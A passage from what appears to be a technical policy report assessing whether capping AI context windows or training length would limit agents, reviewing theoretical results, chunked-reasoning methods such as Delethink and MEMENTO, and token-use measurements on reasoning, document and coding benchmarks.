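| Quantified logic puzzle, 10 variables | 151,661 tokens | 649 tokens |
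| Einstein's puzzle, 5 houses with 5 attributes | 151,192 tokens | 3,335 tokens |

Yang and colleagues trained a model with 25 million parameters and a window of 2,048 tokens on Einstein's puzzle, in which the solver works out from clues who owns the fish. It answered 97% of 100 new puzzles correctly. The same model trained without erasing got 25% right, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five houses.

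They also proved that this works for any computation. If a Turing machine takes T steps and uses S cells, a fixed transformer with erasing can reproduce its result with a total number of tokens proportional to T and a maximum sequence length proportional to S. The timing of the erasing matters because a model that condensed its notes after every token would write up to S tokens of notes for each step, bringing the total back up to T × S. In the proof, the model waits until its text is more than twice as long as the notes that would replace it. Each rewriting then follows a comparable amount of new work, so the total grows only by a constant factor.

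Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, proved a similar result for transformers closer to those in use, with ordinary attention and low numerical precision. Their models have to grow slightly as the memory requirement grows. They also trained a small model to solve Sudokus in segments of 512 tokens, each followed by a summary of the search so far. The training puzzles took at most 4,096 tokens to solve, but the model solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which took between 1 and 9 million tokens each.

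The work became up to 2,000 times as long, while the segments stayed the same length. Brösamle and Eckstein explain that this was possible because hard Sudokus need no more memory than easy ones. The training examples also helped, because they came from a solver program that determined exactly what each summary had to contain. An agent working on an unfamiliar codebase has no such program to learn from, though other researchers have trained general language models to reason in similar chunks.

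### The same window with different harnesses

Li and Wang's theorem lets the window grow with the input, but a deployed model has a fixed window. Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue in *Position* that such theorems describe a family of models, one for each input length, and establish little about any single model. Their paper instead keeps the model and its window fixed and varies the context manager, the part of the harness that chooses what enters the window.

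| Context manager | How it works | Computing power on inputs of any length |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | Replaces the contents of a full window with a summary, then reads on | At most constant space |
| Appending to a queue | Reads the front of the stored text, adds a token at the back and moves forward by one | Linear space, meaning memory proportional to the input |
| Reading and writing external memory | Saves text outside the window and fetches it when needed | The full power of a Turing machine |

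With summaries, everything the system retains from the text it has already read must fit in the window. A fixed window has a finite number of possible contents, so the system is no more powerful than a finite-state machine, a device whose only memory is its current state, one of a finite number. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that language models with a finite context are equivalent to finite-state machines. Such a machine can check whether a text contains an even number of commas, but not whether two arbitrarily long texts are identical.

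The queue changes this because it holds the text outside the window. Cui and colleagues show that a window of two tokens is then enough for linear-space computation. They restrict all their context managers to simple operations, because a manager that could run Python programs would give the system full computing power no matter which model it used. Coding agents routinely run programs, so a window cap does not in principle limit what they can compute.

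Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, tested a small system with external memory on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. In one setting, a model worked out the answer in a single response. In the other, it chose one operation at a time and calculated the result, and software wrote that result back into the stored expression. At 30 operations, accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher in the second setting for the three models tested. On short expressions, the second setting sometimes did no better or even worse, because each extra step was another chance to make a mistake. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the way an agent accesses its memory can also change how fast the resources needed for a task grow, even when storage is plentiful.

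A harness can also divide work among several windows. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study models that delegate sub-tasks to fresh copies of themselves, as agents do with sub-agents. Each copy returns only its result, and the contexts of waiting copies are stored outside the window. Yang and colleagues prove that with a window of length S, a model that summarizes its context can solve problems that need memory proportional to S, and that no other single-context method can do better. (Cui and colleagues' constant is the same result for a window that doesn't grow.) With unlimited layers of delegation, a model can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in S.

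In one test, a small model had to work out whether a player could force a win on a 4×4 Go board. The largest active context was 16,356 tokens with an ordinary chain of thought, 595 with PENCIL and 54 with delegation. A cap on each call's context would have to be very low to prevent such a search, because it doesn't count stored contexts.

Delegation doesn't help with reading in the same way. Yang and colleagues point out that a call still needs room for the text it has to read, so the main difficulty in finding a fact in a long document is getting the right passage into the window. In principle, a window limit can interfere more with document work than with a long search, which is the opposite of what a selective limit should do.

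### Comparing two long documents

The simplest task on which summaries fail is to read one string, then a second, and decide whether they are the same. Suppose the first string has 1,000 binary digits and the summary has room for 900. There are 2^1000 possible strings but only 2^900 possible summaries, so at least two different strings must share a summary. Once the first string has left the window, the system cannot tell which of those two it was. If the second string matches one of them, the system gives the same answer whichever string came first, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. A larger window only raises the string length at which this happens.

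The same problem arises when a lawyer uses the system to compare two versions of a contract. If each version fills several windows, the system has to summarize the first before it reads the second, and the summary may not record whether a notice period was 30 days or 60. Storage that the model can reread solves this, because the harness can fetch the first paragraph of each version, have the model compare them, and move on to the next pair. The window then only has to hold two paragraphs and a record of the current position. A program could also compare checksums, short codes that almost always differ if the texts differ, but they would not show where the changes are.

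Tirmazi and colleagues work out how long a summary must be to answer any set of later questions. They compare compaction to a game in which Alice knows the agent's history and sends Bob one message. Bob then receives a question and must answer it from the message alone. The shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so in this game. Computer scientists have studied such games for decades, so many of the required lengths are already known.

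In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a list of 15,000 items and told it that later questions would only ask whether an item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses. A Bloom filter, a compact table of bits designed for such questions, made far fewer errors at the same size. A control experiment showed that the service's errors came from information lost in compaction. The summary therefore kept much less of the needed information than its length allowed, and further compactions could only lose more. The test was unusually demanding because every item mattered equally, whereas much of an agent's history consists of old file contents and test reports that it will never need again.

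### Fixed windows and trained models

The limits in these theorems apply to inputs that grow without end, and even a window of ordinary size can hold an enormous number of different inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 32,000 tokens has 100,000^32,000, or 10^160,000, possible contents. A laptop is also a finite-state machine in this sense. The limit on summarizing therefore matters when a task requires more detail than the window can hold, but it doesn't prevent an agent from doing a month of work if its notes always fit.

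The positive results have a different weakness, in that they prove suitable weights exist but not that training will find them. Brösamle and Eckstein saw this in their Sudoku experiments, where a six-layer model that learned to solve the puzzles in segments did badly when trained on unbroken chains of thought of up to 16,384 tokens, even on puzzles well below that length. Adding two layers fixed the problem, but doubling the numerical precision made almost no difference. Cui and colleagues likewise caution that a proof of what a model can compute doesn't settle whether it can learn a method or use it reliably.

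An operator therefore cannot use these theorems to determine what a window of a given size would prevent a particular agent from doing. If the record of earlier attempts in METR's debugging example takes up 2,000 tokens, a 32,000-token cap will hardly affect the work, but if it takes up 200,000, the agent will have to leave out part of the record or store it elsewhere.

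## How much context long chains of thought need

Small reasoning models write about 5,000 tokens on a typical competition mathematics problem and 15,000 to 20,000 on a hard one. In *InftyThink+*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the average lengths below for two models, each before and after reinforcement learning. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, AIME is a harder American contest for school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

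| Model | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 5,300 | 10,500 | 17,100 | 15,500 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 5,900 | 15,500 | 18,300 | 18,100 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 4,500 | 8,100 | 15,000 | 14,900 |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 6,300 | 12,300 | 17,200 | 18,700 |

Chains of thought grow when developers train models to reason for longer. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained the same R1-Distill model to reason for up to 96K tokens, and its average chain grew to 36,000 tokens on AIME 2024 and 42,000 on AIME 2025. Models can use far more on harder problems. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) let a model with 4 billion parameters use up to 256K tokens per problem on a set of olympiad questions. Its accuracy was 41% with 16K tokens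 and 58% with 256K. Research questions and full proofs probably need at least as much, since these contest problems have short answers that a strong student can find in a few hours.

Lengths also vary widely around the average. In MATH500 tests by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*), right answers averaged 3,000 to 6,000 tokens and wrong ones 15,000 to 23,000. Part of the difference arises because harder problems take longer and fail more often, and part because models sometimes repeat the same reasoning until they run out of context. A cap at 20,000 tokens would therefore cut off many attempts that were going to fail anyway, along with some of the most valuable successes.

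A 200,000-token cap on the context window would be several times larger than any of these averages. It would affect only the longest attempts, and only if the model had to keep its whole chain of thought in context.

### Does long-context training improve reasoning?

Capping the length of training sequences could do more harm than capping the served window, because the ability to use long text may support reasoning in general. Yang and colleagues tested this link by making versions of one model that could use different amounts of context, then giving each the same reasoning training.

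They made several versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has a context window of 8K tokens, by multiplying its rotary base by factors from 1 to 64. They fine-tuned each version on up to 20,000 correct mathematical solutions of at most 8K tokens, and separately on a similar number of solutions between 8K and 16K tokens. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, averaged over five attempts per problem.

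| Rotary base | Effective context length | Before fine-tuning | After short solutions | After long solutions | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 9K | 24.4% | 50.7% | 58.9% | 54.8% |
| ×4 | 21K | 20.4% | 52.8% | 61.2% | 57.0% |
| ×8 | 29K | 19.0% | 53.1% | 62.2% | 57.7% |
| ×16 | 32K | 17.3% | 54.4% | 64.3% | 59.4% |
| ×32 | 21K | 15.2% | 53.8% | 62.0% | 57.9% |
| ×64 | 17K | 14.2% | 53.3% | 62.4% | 57.8% |

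The version with the longest effective context did best, scoring 4.6 points above the unmodified model. Accuracy was only loosely related to effective context length, though, since the ×64 version beat the ×4 version despite having a shorter effective context. Raising the base also lowered accuracy at first, and raised it only after the models had learned to write long solutions.

Part of the gain arose because solutions of 8K to 16K tokens don't fit in the unmodified model's window, so it could not learn from them properly. But the ×16 version also gained 3.7 points from the short solutions, which do fit. The likely cause there is the length of what the models wrote during the test. After training on short solutions, the unmodified model's wrong answers averaged 23,000 tokens, more than twice its effective length, while those of the ×16 version averaged 15,000. In long failed solutions from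 other models, Yang and colleagues found phrases repeated endlessly and expressions miscopied from the original problem.

The largest effect came from Qwen2.5-Math, a 7-billion-parameter model that started with an even shorter window of 4K tokens. After the same kind of fine-tuning, it averaged 15.0% on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Multiplying the rotary base by 16 beforehand raised that to 26.7%, and blending in some weights from a related model with a million-token window raised it to 28.0%. The average solution became three times as long, at about 21,600 tokens. Keeping this model at 4K would have lost nearly half of the AIME score it could reach.

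The improvement extended to other subjects. The ×16 version of Llama 3 gained 4.7 points on GPQA and 6.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. It also gained 3.2 points on science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a knowledge test with short questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that long-context training helps reasoning even on short inputs. But they don't report how long the answers to the MMLU questions were, so the gain on MMLU could also come from having room for a longer chain of thought.

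More context than the task required did not help. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5, one with a million-token window and the ordinary one with 32K. The million-token version scored 18.1% on AIME and the ordinary one 20.6%. Blends of the two did slightly better than either, at 21.0% and 21.6%. The million-token version also did no better than the ordinary one on demanding retrieval tests at 32K, so its larger window had not improved its use of context at the lengths these solutions reached.

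The study has limits. Most of the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest, Phi-4 with 14 billion, gained only 1.3 points on MATH500. All the reasoning training was supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues also compare four public models with 32K windows to four with 128K windows. The 128K group averages 49.5% on AIME, and the 32K group averages 43.3%. This comparison is weak evidence because the developers used different training data. Scores within the 128K group alone range from 14.7% to 74.7%.

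The controlled results suggest that a model needs an effective context about as long as the chains it will write in one piece. This also counts against limiting training length to 4K or 8K tokens. The study gives no evidence that a 32K limit would hurt reasoning, at least on contest problems that take about 20,000 tokens.

### Reasoning in 8K chunks

Those results assume that the window holds the whole chain of thought. Aghajohari and colleagues dropped that assumption with a method called Delethink, which works as follows:

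1. The model reads the problem and writes up to 8K tokens of reasoning.
2. If it has not finished, the software clears the window and puts back the problem, the first hundred tokens of reasoning (which may contain a plan) and the last 4K tokens.
3. The model continues for up to 4K more tokens.
4. The software repeats the reset until the model gives an answer or has used five rounds.

With chunks of C tokens, a carry-over of m tokens and I rounds, the model can write this much in total:

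C + (I − 1) × (C − m) = 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K

The window never holds more than the problem and about 8K tokens of reasoning. The method is "Markovian" because each step depends only on a current state of limited size, which here is the carried-over text.

Aghajohari and colleagues trained R1-Distill this way for 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. The model earned a reward only for a correct final answer, and every chunk that led to the answer shared the credit. Training therefore favoured chunks that ended with whatever the next chunk needed. For comparison, they trained the same model to reason for 24K tokens in a single window.

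The Delethink model scored higher than the comparison model on three mathematics contests, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and matched or slightly beat it on science questions and programming. A third model, trained to reason for only 8K tokens in total, scored 5.5 points below the Delethink model. The extra 16K tokens of reasoning were therefore useful, even though the Delethink model never had all of its reasoning in context at once.

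The difference grew when the researchers allowed more reasoning than in training. The comparison model stopped improving at about 24K tokens, but the Delethink model kept improving up to 128K. It solved some AIME problems only after reasoning for up to 140K tokens. The run that produced the 36K and 42K averages used 23 rounds instead of five, still with 8K chunks, and reached 49% on AIME 2024 after only 150 more training steps.

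Delethink also makes training on long chains cheaper. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training with chains averaging 94,000 tokens would take one Nvidia H100 chip 27 months with an ordinary window and 7 months with Delethink. Delethink saves no computation below about 30,000 tokens, because the model has to reprocess the carried-over text after every reset. Developers who want very long reasoning thus have a commercial reason to train models to work across resets, whether or not anyone restricts the window.

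Smaller chunks worked less well. Aghajohari and colleagues repeated the 24K training with chunks of 4K and 2K, carrying half of each chunk into the next. The 4K version scored slightly below the 8K version. The 2K version started far behind and remained far behind, although training still lifted it above the original model. Without training, R1-Distill models with 2K chunks almost never reached an answer before the tokens ran out.

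### Larger models without special training

Aghajohari and colleagues lacked the resources to train larger models, so they tested two existing ones, OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion). They had both models reason in chunks without training them to do so. With 16K chunks, Qwen3 matched or exceeded its ordinary performance and GPT-OSS came close to its own. With 8K chunks, both fell behind and gained less from additional reasoning.

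The chunked models also solved nearly the same problems. If a GPQA question counts as solved when most attempts reached the right answer, GPT-OSS solved 161 in chunks and 159 in an ordinary window, and Qwen3 solved 138 either way. On each year's AIME, the totals differed by at most one problem.

With 8K chunks, the R1-Distill models did about equally well whether the software carried over 1K tokens or 7K, but Qwen3 did better with more, especially on AIME and programming. Aghajohari and colleagues point out that Qwen3 was built for a larger context window (256K rather than 32K) and writes longer chains on those tasks.

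A model solving a crossword has to remember every word already in the grid, but Delethink deletes those words unless the model writes them out again near the end of a chunk. On 7×7 grids, both models did about as well in chunks as in an ordinary window, but on 14×14 grids they did worse in chunks. The result fits the theorem that equates the window with memory, since a model may need only a few intermediate results at any time to write a contest proof, but it needs the whole grid to solve a crossword.

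Splitting the reasoning into shorter windows may even make some models work for longer in total. Aghajohari and colleagues took the comparison model, trained to reason in a single 24K window, and ran it in 8K chunks with a larger total allowance. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by nearly 4 points. They suggest that the model tends to stop as its window approaches the training length, and that frequent resets keep it from getting there. With 16K chunks, most of the effect disappeared.

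### Carrying a summary forward

The last 4K tokens of a chunk may include a dead end and omit an important result from earlier. The model can instead write a summary at the end of each round and begin the next with only the problem and that summary. To teach this, *InftyThink* (2025) cut existing long chains of thought into segments, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model summarize each one, and trained smaller models on the resulting sequences of reasoning and summaries.

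Yan and colleagues added reinforcement learning so that the model learns from its successes when to stop a round and what to keep. Segments ran to about 6K tokens and summaries to 1K, with up to five rounds in training. The R1-Distill model reached 50.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 38.8% after reinforcement learning in an ordinary window. It also beat Delethink's published results for the same starting model and training data. The advantage was much smaller for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which scored 52.3%, compared with 50.3% in an ordinary window.

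The model learned, among other things, how to write summaries for its own use. Before reinforcement learning, replacing R1-Distill's summaries with those of another model raised its AIME 2024 score by 2.9 points. Afterwards, the same replacement lowered the score by 2.5 points. Forcing a summary after every 5K tokens, instead of letting the model choose when to summarize, also lowered the score by 2.5 points.

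Wu and colleagues applied this approach to much longer reasoning. In their method, the model reasons for up to 16K tokens, updates a summary of at most 2K and starts again. The context window must hold the problem, the old summary, the new reasoning and the new summary, which take a little over 20K tokens. After training, their 4-billion-parameter model improved from 40% to nearly 70% on the November 2025 HMMT contest as its total allowance grew from 16K to 512K tokens. Before this training, the model improved from 39.8% to 56.7% with twelve rounds.

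They then selected problems that the untrained model had failed in all of 256 ordinary attempts. With 256K tokens of reasoning in rounds and 16 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 20% of them and the trained model nearly 35%. The additional rounds therefore made it possible to solve some problems that repeated short attempts had not solved. On AIME 2025, however, the trained model scored 74.9% in rounds, while a specialized reasoning model of the same size scored 81.3% with ordinary chains of up to 81K tokens.

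Wu and colleagues also tested how short a round can be. For the untrained model, shortening rounds from 16K to 8K tokens made little difference, although a fifth of the rounds ended before the model reached an answer. At 4K, nearly half ended early and accuracy dropped substantially. The summaries contained so little progress that the model tended to start over. Very short summaries also hurt accuracy, and summaries of two paragraphs or more worked best.

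The largest models trained this way come from Microsoft. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) taught models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries 194. Once the model finishes a summary, the software deletes the block from the KV cache, and the model continues with all the summaries so far. Like PENCIL, MEMENTO erases finished work, but it does so in general reasoning models.

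| Average accuracy over five groups of tests | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| Fine-tuned on the same solutions without summaries | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuned to delete blocks and keep summaries | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 67.4% | not trained |

With the blocks deleted, the smaller model scored 6.3 points lower and the larger one 3.5 points lower. About half of each drop came from the fine-tuning data, since models trained on the same solutions without summaries also got worse. The deletion itself accounts for the remaining 3.3 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. Reinforcement learning then brought the smaller model to within two points of the original.

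On AIME 2026, the smaller model's peak KV cache fell from 2.41 GB to 1.02 GB. In one of the paper's examples, 23,000 tokens took up 3.41 GB, which suggests that the peak fell from about 16,000 tokens to 7,000. Reinforcement learning raised it again to about 10,000. Because the reward depended only on accuracy, the model began to write fewer and longer blocks, and Kontonis and colleagues had to cap each block at 7,000 tokens. A model that has learned to work with little context may still use more when more is available.

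In their method, the model computes a summary's keys and values while it can still attend to the full block, so these stored numbers carry information that the summary's words do not. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed these numbers from the summaries alone, the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. A limit on the number of tokens in the window would not restrict this information. A rule that made the software restart from plain text would remove it, but developers could respond by training models to restart from text, as Wu and colleagues did.

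Condensing old reasoning sometimes works better than keeping all of it. *Test-time Recursive Thinking* (2026) tests a looser version of Markovian reasoning on AIME 2025, in which earlier answers accumulate in the context window. Accuracy came close to the baseline with 32K tokens of context, but levelled off at about 93% with 128K to 256K. The paper attributes this plateau to old reasoning diluting the useful parts. The paper's proposed method instead keeps a short list of what worked and what to avoid. The list takes up less than 1.5% of the context, and accuracy continued to improve.

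| Work | Largest model trained | Kept after a reset | Reasoning per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghajohari and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | The last 4K tokens | 8K, then 4K |
| Yan and colleagues | 4 billion | One summary of up to 1K | About 6K |
| Wu and colleagues | 4 billion | One summary of up to 2K | Up to 16K |
| Kontonis and colleagues | 32 billion | All summaries, with their stored keys and values | About 1K, at most 7K in reinforcement learning |

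### What a window cap would cost reasoning

These experiments favour a selective limit in one respect. Capping the window at 32,000 tokens, far below the 200,000 considered earlier, would probably do very little harm to performance on contest mathematics and science questions. Large models lost almost nothing with 16K chunks even without extra training, and training made 8K enough for small ones. The effect on research-level work is less certain, because a long proof with many lemmas, or a calculation with a large table of intermediate results, may resemble the big crossword more than an AIME problem.

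The effect of capping the length of training sequences is harder to judge, because most of these models had already learned from long unbroken chains of thought before they were trained to work in rounds. Yan and colleagues came closest to testing it. They took a Qwen3 base model that had no reasoning training after pretraining and fine-tuned it on segments of about 6K tokens with summaries. Before any reinforcement learning, it scored 43.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 44.1% for the same base model fine-tuned on complete chains. So a developer might be able to teach long reasoning with short sequences if the model learns to reason in rounds.

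That condition is a problem for anyone who wants the cap to restrain agents. A model that reasons in rounds has to record its progress before a reset and resume from the record afterwards, and an agent has to do the same after compaction. The skill appears to transfer to some extent. Wu and colleagues trained their model only on mathematics, but it also improved on science problems and made better use of other methods that feed a model's earlier work back to it.

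None of these experiments tested agents on long tasks, where losing context is a harder problem. In mathematics, the software can restate the whole problem after every reset, and a model that has lost an intermediate result can derive it again. An agent that has lost the record of which files it changed, or which fix it already tried, may repeat the work or undo it by mistake.

Imposing a cap without training the model to work across resets would not fully avoid the problem, because Aghajohari and colleagues found much of that skill in models that had received no such training. With a cap of 16K tokens or more, reasoning would lose little even without the training. A tight cap would also give developers another reason to add the training, because trained models could reason for hundreds of thousands of tokens while keeping each context window within the cap.

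## How much context document work and agent tasks need

Contest problems are only a few hundred tokens long, but in document work the material alone can be larger than the context window. The estimates below assume 500 words to a page, four characters to a token and ten tokens to a line of code.

| Job | Size | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A contract | 30 pages | 20,000 |
| Two versions of a long contract | 100 pages each | 133,000 |
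| Fifty research papers | 46,000 characters each | 575,000 |
| A case file | 1,000 pages | 667,000 |
| A medium-sized codebase | 100,000 lines | 1,000,000 |

The paper length used here comes from *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026), which gives an example of three machine-learning papers totaling about 138,000 characters. Both contract jobs would fit under a cap of 200,000 tokens. The papers and the case file need about three times as much, and the codebase would not fit even within GPT-6.2 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens.

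Pages with charts or drawings take more tokens than plain text, because the model may need an image of the page as well as its words. *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) describes a collection of professional documents from ten fields, including law, insurance, engineering and healthcare. The median task draws on 27 pages, and the longest document has 873. In about a third of the tasks, the evidence is mainly visual, such as a floor plan or a wiring diagram. About 71% of tasks require at least two dependent steps, such as finding a serial number that determines which diagram applies, and 12% require ten or more.

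Mehta and colleagues also tested models on GDP.pdf, a public set of 100 such tasks. Each input contained the question, a guide to the likely pages, the full text and up to 16 page images. The inputs ran from 6,000 to 240,000 tokens, with a median of 87,000, and most of the tokens came from the images. Twelve inputs were under 32K tokens, 28 were within 64K and 81 were within 128K. Most of these tasks would therefore fit whole under a 128K cap, but nearly nine in ten would exceed a 32K cap unless the harness supplied the document in pieces.

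### Reasoning over a whole text

A model may be unable to reason over a whole document even when the document fits in its context window. RULER, the standard test of finding facts hidden in a long text, no longer separates the leading models well, according to *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026). Newer tests, with questions that depend on the whole text, are much harder. In *LongBench Pro* (2026), models averaged above 80 out of 100 at finding information and at putting passages back in order, but 57.7 at combining information from many places and below 49 at tracking consistency across the text.

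*Trained Agentic Context Management* also covers OOLONG-synth, which joins many small classification problems into one document and asks for totals, such as how many items belong to a category. GPT-5.4 began to do worse on this task once the document exceeded about 40,000 tokens, a small fraction of its million-token limit.

Difficulty matters as well as length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on synthetic tasks that all have 128K tokens of text, with questions that get harder in several ways. Several models did well on the easier questions, but every model's score fell sharply on the harder ones. All these models came out before autumn 2026, and newer ones probably do better.

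On the GDP.pdf benchmark, an answer passes only if it meets every item on an expert's checklist. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the public leaderboard in July 2026 with 30.7%. The benchmark keeps only tasks that at least two leading models had failed, which lowers the scores. Length alone does not explain the failures, since Kimi-K2.7, an open-weight model, passed none of the 12 tasks under 32K tokens but 10.5% of the 19 over 128K.

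Mehta and colleagues then trained Kimi-K2.7 on 1,465 similar tasks, using its full context window. Its pass rate rose from 11.0% to 24.5% overall and from 10.5% to 30.3% on the longest inputs. A developer who capped training sequences at 32K tokens could not have included the longer documents in full. A cap on training length would therefore probably hurt document work more than contest reasoning.

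### When reading in pieces is enough

A model that can search a document does not have to load all of it. Belcak and colleagues stored each document as a file and gave the model a command line with search tools. The model searched for a name or phrase, read up to 8,000 characters around a match and searched again. When its context reached 12,000 tokens, it wrote a summary and continued from the summary, so its context never exceeded 16,000 tokens. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models the full text.

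| Test | Material | Claude Opus 4.5, full text | Claude Opus 4.5, in pieces | GPT-5.6 Sol, full text | GPT-5.6 Sol, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Texts of 8,000 to about 2 million words | 68.0% | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| LOONG | Several reports, legal cases or papers at once | 70.1% | 79.3% | 79.3% | 82.7% |
| AA-LCR | Document sets averaging 100,000 tokens | 65.0% | 84.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |
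| RULER | Synthetic texts of 256K and 500K tokens | 62.5% | 95.7% | 65.5% | 96.4% |

The comparison overstates the advantage of reading in pieces. On LOONG, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 200 tokens per question with the full text and about 4,200 when reading in pieces, so much of its gain may come from extra reasoning. The RULER texts were also too long for its 200,000-token window. On LongBench v2, the two methods produced similar amounts of output and scored about the same. It is safer to conclude that a 16K cap barely lowered these models' scores on questions of this type.

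Reading in pieces works when the question supplies something to search for. One LOONG question asked about citations among three papers, and the model answered it by searching two of them for the name of the third. The search program scanned both files in full, but only the matching lines entered the context window. A cap on the window limits only what the model reads, so such a program can still scan whole files.

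The method is less reliable when nothing in the question points to the evidence. Mehta and colleagues mention questions about employee benefits whose answers depend on a footnote three pages after the table it qualifies. A model that has found the table may stop before reaching the footnote. A text search also cannot find a room on a floor plan, and converting drawings to text loses some of what they show.

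Contradictions are harder still, because any passage may conflict with any other. Split into pieces of 8,000 tokens, the case file in the table above has 84 pieces, which make

84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs

Each pair fits in a 32K window, but reading every pair takes about 56 million tokens, roughly 84 times the length of the file. The model could instead list the claims in each piece and compare the lists, but it would miss any conflict involving a claim it left out. Loading the whole file doesn't guarantee that the model will find every conflict either, given the low consistency scores on LongBench Pro.

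Counting is easier to divide among agents. On OOLONG-synth, a smaller model that used more agents as the document grew matched GPT-5.4 on documents of more than 40,000 tokens. Tight context limits therefore do the most damage where the evidence is visual, unsearchable or spread across pairs of distant passages, as it is for many legal, engineering and scientific questions.

### How many tokens agents use

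An agent can use millions of tokens in total while its context window holds only a few tens of thousands at a time. Belcak and colleagues ran a simple coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, without removing any of its history. Claude Opus 4.5 used about 890,000 tokens per issue on average, but the largest context in its median run was 32,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were about 240,000 and 18,000. Some runs were much longer, with contexts reaching 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 173,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

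Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, recorded ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 42 sessions used 993 million tokens. As in the earlier coding example, most of these were repeated history, with cached text that the model reread making up 94.8% of the total. New text, including the model's own output, made up at most 52 million tokens.

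The context also held much more than the current request needed. The average call reread 70,000 tokens in the first tenth of a long session and 372,000 in the last tenth. Within a single long request, the amount grew only 1.4-fold, so most of the context was left over from earlier requests. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting every request with a fresh context would have cut energy use by about 60%, assuming the agent would have made the same calls without the older history. They did not test that assumption.

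Total token budgets are hard to compare with window sizes for the same reason. In a February 2026 note on harnesses, METR gave its budgets per run as 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. These are 40 times the models' windows of 200,000 and 400,000 tokens. METR does not specify whether the budgets include repeated text, and the answer makes a large difference. If each step adds s tokens and the harness removes nothing, filling a window of W tokens uses a total of about

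W² / (2s)

If each step adds 2,500 tokens and METR counts the whole context again at every step, Claude Opus 4.5 would reach its limit of 8 million tokens by filling its context window once. GPT-5 would reach its limit of 16 million when its context grew to about 283,000 tokens. If METR counts only new text, each model could fill its window 40 times.

The token budgets probably did not limit these agents' performance. When METR quadrupled Claude Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code, the model's time horizon barely changed. METR said in July 2026 that the limits in its original time horizon study were also high enough for success rates to level off.

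Using more tokens doesn't reliably improve success on shorter tasks either. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each SWE-bench Verified issue. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents more often reopened and re-edited the same files.

A cap on total tokens limits, to some extent, how long a task an agent can complete. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, plotted the fewest tokens with which any agent solved each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rises with the time a person needs for the task, though individual tasks vary widely around the trend. Bai and colleagues found only a modest link between token use and human time on SWE-bench Verified, where nearly all the tasks take a person less than four hours.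 On about 7% of the issues that experts rated at under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than on the average issue rated at over an hour.

Capping the context window can also make a limit on total tokens less restrictive, if that limit counts repeated text. When Belcak and colleagues held Claude Opus 4.5 to 16,000 tokens of context, its total fell from about 890,000 tokens per issue to 320,000. It still solved 68.8% of the issues, compared with 70.0% without the cap.

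### Tasks that need little background

METR's tasks may understate how much context matters, because METR designed most of them so that a skilled outsider could start right away. Much paid work depends on knowing a codebase, a client or the reasons for earlier decisions. When METR gave outside contractors a few issues from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. They presumably spent much of the extra time learning the background.

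An agent under a tight cap could therefore keep its time horizon on METR's tasks and still do badly at maintaining a large product. This partly supports a limit, because the cap would restrict more real work than the benchmark suggests. But it would also restrict ordinary software maintenance, legal work and research, which draw on the same kind of background.

Other long jobs, such as converting 10,000 short files to a new format, need hardly any memory, so a cap on the context window would not stop them.

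### Why a fuller window can make agents worse

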